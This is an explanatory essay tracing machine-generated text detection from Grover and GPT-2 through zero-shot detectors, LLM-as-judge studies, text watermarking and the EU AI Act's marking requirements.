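| Word statistics | GPT-2, top-k sampling with *k* = 40 | 97% for the smallest GPT-2, 93% for the largest |
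| Word statistics | GPT-2, sampling from the full list | 88% for the smallest, 74% for the largest |
| Probabilities from the largest GPT-2 | GPT-2, top-k sampling with *k* = 40 | 83% to 85% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Largest GPT-2 | About 95% |

A detector using simple word statistics beat one using GPT-2's own probabilities by about ten points on text generated with top-k sampling. This is a poor test of the Grover team's claim because the word-statistics detector had learned from examples and GPT-2 had not. A better test is OpenAI's comparison of RoBERTa with a fine-tuned GPT-2 of equal size, in which RoBERTa was consistently more accurate. Solaiman and colleagues thought RoBERTa had an advantage in detection because it reads in both directions, although it is less useful for writing. They described their findings as partly contrary to Grover's.

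OpenAI did not report a result for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned as a detector. That detector would have been the closest equivalent to Grover-Mega, and it might have beaten RoBERTa. But a defender could reach 95% accuracy with RoBERTa, which is less than a quarter of the generator's size and from a different model family.

### Why the two results might differ

A generator was better than BERT at detecting generated text in the Grover experiments, but in OpenAI's experiments RoBERTa did better than a generator. Nobody in 2019 varied the differences between the experiments one at a time, so any explanation for the differing results is conjecture.

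The number of examples may be the most important difference. The Grover team gave its detectors 5,000 machine-written articles, while OpenAI had about 250,000 samples for each model and sampling setting. A detector that resembles the generator may already encode useful patterns that a different model has to learn from examples. With enough examples, the advantage of resemblance could disappear. The number of examples might also explain why classifiers based on word counts did so well for OpenAI and so badly in the GLTR study, where they had only a few hundred texts and were tested on new sources.

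RoBERTa was also a stronger model than BERT. BERT was originally limited to 512 tokens, so the Grover team had to adapt it to process articles of up to 1,024, and it had not been pretrained on the added positions. OpenAI tested RoBERTa on passages of 510 tokens.

The kind of text may also matter, because Grover had trained on the same collection of news that its detectors had to classify, whereas GPT-2's text covered many subjects. Finally, the Grover team reported accuracy at the sampling setting that was hardest for each detector. OpenAI's top-p samples used values of *p* between 0.8 and 1, some of which were probably easier to detect, so OpenAI's 95% and Grover's 92% are not directly comparable.

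### Samples instead of weights

Defenders can train a detector on a generator's outputs without having its weights, though they need a large collection of those outputs. In May 2019 OpenAI published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2, six months before it released the largest model's weights. It later fine-tuned its RoBERTa detector on the largest model's outputs.

Text from a somewhat weaker generator may be enough to train a good detector. Solaiman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on top-p text from different sizes of GPT-2 and tested it on top-p text from the largest. Accuracy was 79.3% after training on the smallest model's text, 95.7% with text from the 774-million-parameter version, and 96.0% with the largest model's own text. The 774-million version was publicly available from August, so a defender could then have built a nearly equivalent detector without any output from the withheld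 model.

Samples are less useful for training a detector if their sampling method differs from that of the text it has to detect. The next table shows how well RoBERTa detected text from the largest GPT-2 after training on samples from the same model, some of them generated with a different method.

| Training text | Tested on top-k | Tested on top-p | Tested on the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 99.1% | 73.3% | 50.2% |
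| Top-p, *p* from 0.8 to 1 | 96.4% | 96.0% | 94.4% |

A detector trained only on top-k text did no better than guessing on text that GPT-2 sampled from its full list of words. Training on top-p text worked much better, but OpenAI's May collection contained only top-k and full-list samples. Researchers who have the weights can generate text with any method instead of depending on what the developer publishes. A developer can also fix this problem by publishing a wider range of samples or letting researchers request them.

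Zellers considered giving researchers limited access to a model without sharing its weights, but he thought this would either fail to prevent misuse or hamper research on defences. His essay doesn't discuss publishing a large collection of outputs, which would avoid part of this dilemma because a fixed collection can't produce new articles on request.

Outputs are a poorer substitute for the weights when the adversary fine-tunes the generator. OpenAI found that detection accuracy dropped to 76% when it fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and left the detector unchanged. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings and found, in a small sample, that Grover's zero-shot detection was much worse on the resulting text than on ordinary GPT-2 text. A defender with the weights could fine-tune the model in the same way and train a detector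 on its output. But public release also gives the adversary the weights needed for fine-tuning.

Even if defenders need the weights, the developer can share them only with defenders, as both teams did for a time. OpenAI shared the larger models with four research partners, but negotiating the agreements took a lot of work. It also recognised that each additional partner increased the chance of a leak, and that private sharing could disadvantage researchers with few resources. These practical arguments for public release do not depend on whether a generator is the best detector of its own text.

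### From detectable to safe to release

High accuracy in a balanced test does not make a generator safe to release, because people write most articles on a real platform. That is why about nine in ten flags were wrong in the earlier example, in which 1% of articles were machine-written and the detector made errors on 8% of both kinds. In general, if a share π of articles is machine-written, and the detector flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of human-written ones, then

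$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

The even split of errors is an assumption. The Grover team reported overall accuracy on a test with equal numbers of human and machine articles, and a detector that missed 15% of machine articles and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones would also score 92%. Almost half of its flags would then be right. With an even split, the results at different accuracies are as follows.

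| Accuracy on both kinds of article | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 92% | 10% |
| 95% | 16% |
| 99.9% | 91% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

In August OpenAI wrote that a deployed detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of generated text. In November it judged that even its own detector, which was 95% accurate, was not accurate enough to use alone. It recommended combining detection with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as how fast an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address. Platforms already relied on metadata to find coordinated abuse by human writers, so defenders would have more recourse against private generators than the Grover paper suggested.

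Zellers and the rest of the Grover team suggested that platforms scan news articles as YouTube scans videos, but they did not propose automatic removal either. They wanted people to review the results, partly because the detector might have social biases.

A detector that rarely flags human writing can be useful even if it misses most generated text. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover still labelled nearly all human-written texts correctly, and suggested that if it flagged even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, an expert would have reason to be suspicious. That inference holds only if the detector flags far fewer than 1% of human texts, which a small sample cannot establish.

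Release also helps adversaries test their text before they publish it, a risk OpenAI acknowledged when it published its RoBERTa detector. If Grover misses 8% of its own articles, a forger with the same detector would need to generate about a dozen articles to get one that passes. The Grover team tried a related method, generating many candidates and selecting among them, but found that it did not work well for long texts. Defenders can respond by retraining their detector and keeping the new version private.

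Even a perfect detector of machine writing would not detect false news. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this with Grover-Mega in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They had Grover's generator add answers to questions about CNN articles, then checked the answers by hand. The true answers represented a responsible writer's use of an autocomplete tool, and the false ones represented a propagandist's. The Grover detector could easily detect when a machine had added a sentence, but after fine-tuning on examples of both kinds of answer, it distinguished true from false with 71% accuracy.

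A second experiment reversed the meaning of statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or removing words such as "not", using a language model to find plausible places for the additions. The detector was right 53% of the time when an article had two changes and 65% when it had ten. A language model writes true and false sentences in much the same way, without the changes in style that may appear when a person lies.

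Schuster and colleagues studied small falsehoods in mostly accurate articles, whereas the Grover team had studied articles written entirely by a machine. The objection from Schuster and colleagues becomes more serious as honest writers use language models more, because the label "machine-written" would then apply to much accurate text. Volunteers who could look facts up did better than those who had only the article, so Schuster and colleagues recommended research on checking claims against outside sources. The Grover team had also recognised that their detectors relied on patterns in the wording rather than evidence, and hoped that later detectors would use knowledge of the world.

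## Detection when the strongest generators are closed (2020 to 2026)

In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Customers sent prompts to OpenAI's servers and received text, but not the model's weights. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without releasing its weights either, and Anthropic and Google later offered their strongest models in the same way.

A forger could now rent a much better generator than they could train for $35,000. A defender could buy samples from the same service, but could not fine-tune a copy of the generator as the Grover team had done. The defender often did not know which company's model had generated a text.

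OpenAI had the weights of its own models, but its detector was still inaccurate. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topic. The machine texts came from OpenAI's own generators and those of other organisations. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if 1% of texts were machine-written, fewer than 3% of flagged texts would be machine-written. OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and that people could edit a text to evade it. The company withdrew it for low accuracy on 20 July 2023, less than six months after launch.

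The classifier had a harder task than Grover, which judged only news articles, mostly by a known generator. OpenAI might have done better with a detector for ChatGPT alone, but having the weights of some leading generators was not enough to make a good general detector.

### Borrowing another model

A defender who doesn't have the generator can use a different model to detect its text. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) tried 23 models as zero-shot detectors of text from 15 generators, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

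They used a method called the curvature test, which compares a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. A program blanks out about 15% of the passage, two tokens at a time, and a second language model fills the gaps. After making *k* altered versions, the program calculates

$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

where *x* is the original passage, the $\tilde{x}_i$ are the altered versions, and *p* is the probability that the detector model gives to each. A generator tends to produce passages that it rates as more likely than close variants, so most changes lower the probability and *d* is high. A person does not choose words by the model's probabilities, so changing a few of them usually makes less difference.

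If a machine-written passage has a log-probability of −100 and its altered versions average −112, *d* is 12. A human passage might score −130 and its altered versions −133, so *d* is only 3. The comparison also partly corrects for subject matter. An article on an obscure topic has a low probability, but so do its altered versions. GLTR would show many surprising words in the same article, which would make it look human.

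Each test used 300 human passages and 300 machine-written ones, which the generator had produced from the first 20 tokens of the human passages. Facebook's OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, scored an AUC of 0.81 on ChatGPT's text. OPT-6.7B, a model from the same family with more than fifty times as many parameters, scored 0.58, and the similarly large GPT-J scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

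Across the generators whose own probabilities were available, OPT-125M's average AUC came within 0.07 of what the generators achieved when detecting their own text. Having the generator's weights therefore helped only a little. On text from OPT-6.7B, the AUC was 0.91 for OPT-6.7B itself, 0.87 to 0.89 for other OPT models, and 0.86 for a small model from another family.

Mireshghallah and colleagues explain the small model's success by how it rates human writing. A large model predicts human writing well and gives it high probabilities, so on this test human passages look much like text from another generator. A small model predicts human writing less well and gives it lower probabilities, while machine text from many sources still scores high, which leaves a wider gap. More training had a similar effect to larger size. Among saved copies of the Pythia models from different stages of training,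 the final copy was consistently the worst detector. The 160-million-parameter Pythia came within 0.05 of self-detection no more than about a third of the way through training.

Mireshghallah and colleagues found that a detector usually responds to text from models of its own size or larger, but this part of the explanation does not fit all the results. OPT-6.7B should then have recognised GPT-3's text easily, but its AUC on that text was 0.67. The advantage of small models may also be specific to the curvature test, since small Grover detectors, which were trained on thousands of examples, did worse than large ones.

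### Fifteen models judge one another

By 2026 a defender could ask a chatbot whether a person or a machine had written a text. In September 2026, Yuan, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* with 15 models released between 2023 and 2026. They took 1,000 human texts from a public collection and had each model write 1,000 texts, most of them 150 to 300 words long, to matching prompts. The models sampled from their full list of words, a setting that had defeated some of OpenAI's detectors in 2019. Each model then judged all the texts, including its own, and explained each verdict.

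| Detectors | Mean accuracy | Human texts wrongly flagged | Texts by 2026 models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models from 2023 and early 2024 | 52.0% | 13.0% | 81.9% |
| Five models from 2024 and 2025 | 60.5% | 36.5% | 48.1% |
| Eight models from 2026 | 93.7% | 3.6% | 13.4% |

The oldest models classified almost everything as human, and the middle group wrongly classified more than a third of the human writers as machines. The newest models did far better, although they too had more trouble with text from 2026 models than with older text. The explanations suggest that models had learned to interpret the same features differently. DeepSeek-V3 cited the detail and coherence of a GPT-3.5 text about medical malpractice as signs of a human author. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly classified the same text as machine-written, citing its predictable transitions and even tone. However, a model's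 explanation may be an after-the-fact justification that doesn't describe how it reached its verdict.

An earlier, smaller study by Ji and colleagues (2025) found that six models generally recognised their own text better than other models' text. Yuan and colleagues reused its human texts and prompts but found no consistent advantage for self-detection. They compared each model's accuracy on its own text with its accuracy on text by other models of the same generation. Seven of the 15 differences were statistically significant, four in favour of self-detection and three against. The last column of this table, taken from their full results, shows which other model best detected each model's text.

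| Model | Accuracy on its own text | Difference from text by its contemporaries, in points | Best other detector of its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.9% | −8.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 99.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.2% | −5.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2% | −5.1 | GPT-5.5, 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | +0.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 99.0% | +1.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 99.6% |
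| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.8% | +3.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 99.9% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 85.6% | +5.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 99.2% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best detector overall, with a mean accuracy of 99.2%. It was the most accurate detector on text from each of the 14 other models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate on Gemini's, so no model in the study was the best detector of its own text. Some of the differences in the table probably reflect how hard each model's text is to detect. Three other new models also did clearly worse on Gemini's text than on text from its contemporaries, so Gemini's five-point drop on its own text may not be entirely due to judging itself.

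These results contradict the idea that the best detector of a text is the model that wrote it, but only when models are prompted for a verdict. The Grover team had fine-tuned its detector, whereas Yuan and colleagues gave the models no examples, and a model prompted for a verdict does not calculate the probability it would have given each word. A fine-tuned copy of Gemini might be the best detector of Gemini's text, but only Google could make one with full access to the weights. A defender outside Google can still detect that text very well with a rented model from another company.

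How useful that is depends on the false positive rate. If 1% of texts were machine-written, about one in five flags from a detector with the newest group's average error rates would be right. Gemini would do much better. The same 1,000 human texts counted towards every score, so its highest score, 99.9%, implies that it wrongly flagged at most 3 of them. At that rate, about three quarters of its flags would be right.

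A platform might not get such good results. The human texts came from a collection published in 2024, so newer models may have been trained on some of them, and nobody had tried to disguise the machine texts. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Tufts and others in which purpose-built detectors caught far less machine text when set to keep false positives low. They also note that these detectors often do poorly on unfamiliar generators and subjects.

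### A detector before release

The Grover team wanted developers to release generators so that defenders could turn them into detectors. Alistair Knott and colleagues proposed the opposite order in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release* (2023). A developer would have to demonstrate a reliable detector for its model's output before releasing the model. This puts the work on the developer, which controls how the model writes and so, unlike outside defenders, can make the text easier to detect.

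A watermark makes text detectable by hiding a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. In ordinary sampling, a random number determines the choice between words that fit about equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a text matches them more often than it would by chance.

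In a simplified case, a text has 100 places where two words would do equally well, and the key selects one of them each time. A watermarked text matches the key in all 100 places, while any other text matches it in about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. If an editor redoes half the choices, about 75 will still match, which is five standard deviations above chance. Real editing does more damage, because changing a word also changes the context that the key uses for the next few. With only 10 such places, about one in a thousand ordinary texts would match the key in all of them, which is too many for a platform that checks millions of posts.

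The same arithmetic explains why the watermark is harder to detect in short texts, which contain few word choices, and in factual passages and computer code, where often only one word is correct. A complete rewrite removes the pattern. A missing watermark therefore proves little. Detecting one shows only that the model took part; Anthropic notes that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word, even though a person wrote the original. A watermark also cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, a problem Schuster and colleagues had also found with Grover.

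A company can offer this kind of detection without publishing its weights by keeping the key and letting others submit texts for checking. Outside detection firms such as Pangram do not have the key, so they must look for habits of phrasing instead. The company can also log its generator's output and search the log for a suspicious text, though this raises privacy problems.

### The European marking duty

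Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to make their output detectable. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Goodwin's guide *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Providers that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

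Independent experts drew up the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which sets out one way to comply. Dino Pedreschi, a co-author of the Knott proposal, was a vice-chair of the group that wrote the rules for providers. Companies that sign must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and offer a free tool for detecting their marks. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they also commit to testing both before putting a system on the market. This is close to what Knott and colleagues had asked for, but the tool only has to detect the company's own marks, not machine-written text in general.

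The Code allows companies to restrict use of the tool on text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks and could mislead people. The restriction also makes it harder for a forger to keep editing a text until the tool no longer detects the watermark.

Anthropic has taken this option. Its text detector is in private preview for these groups and some business customers, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it cannot reliably limit the marks to Europe, and it has added them to models released before August.

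### Why open weights weaken a watermark

SynthID-Text and similar methods add a watermark while a program picks each next word. The model's weights supply only the probabilities, so a person who has downloaded them can pick words with a program that doesn't add the watermark. Changing the settings can weaken the watermark even on a company's own servers. Anthropic warns that text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k setting.

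One possible remedy is to put the mark into the weights. The first draft of the European Code suggested that developers of open-weight models do this during training, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The model would then produce marked text whatever sampling program it ran with. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, which might remove the mark. The final Code encourages all model developers to build in watermarking at the model level.

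A forger can also use a model whose developer adds no watermark. About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that accepted the rules for providers. In September the list included none of the Chinese developers whose models Yuan and colleagues tested. Signing is voluntary. A company that has not signed must still mark its output if it offers a system in the EU, but a propagandist running a downloaded model elsewhere has little reason to comply.

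Defenders still need detectors that work from the writing alone for unmarked text. The European Commission's Code, published in June 2026, calls this forensic detection and makes it optional because the method was not yet mature enough to meet the law's standards. Three months later, Yuan and colleagues measured a 3.6% false-positive rate for the newest models, which supports that judgement. Gemini's much lower rate is a reason to revisit the judgement if the rate holds up on new human writing and on text that someone has tried to disguise.
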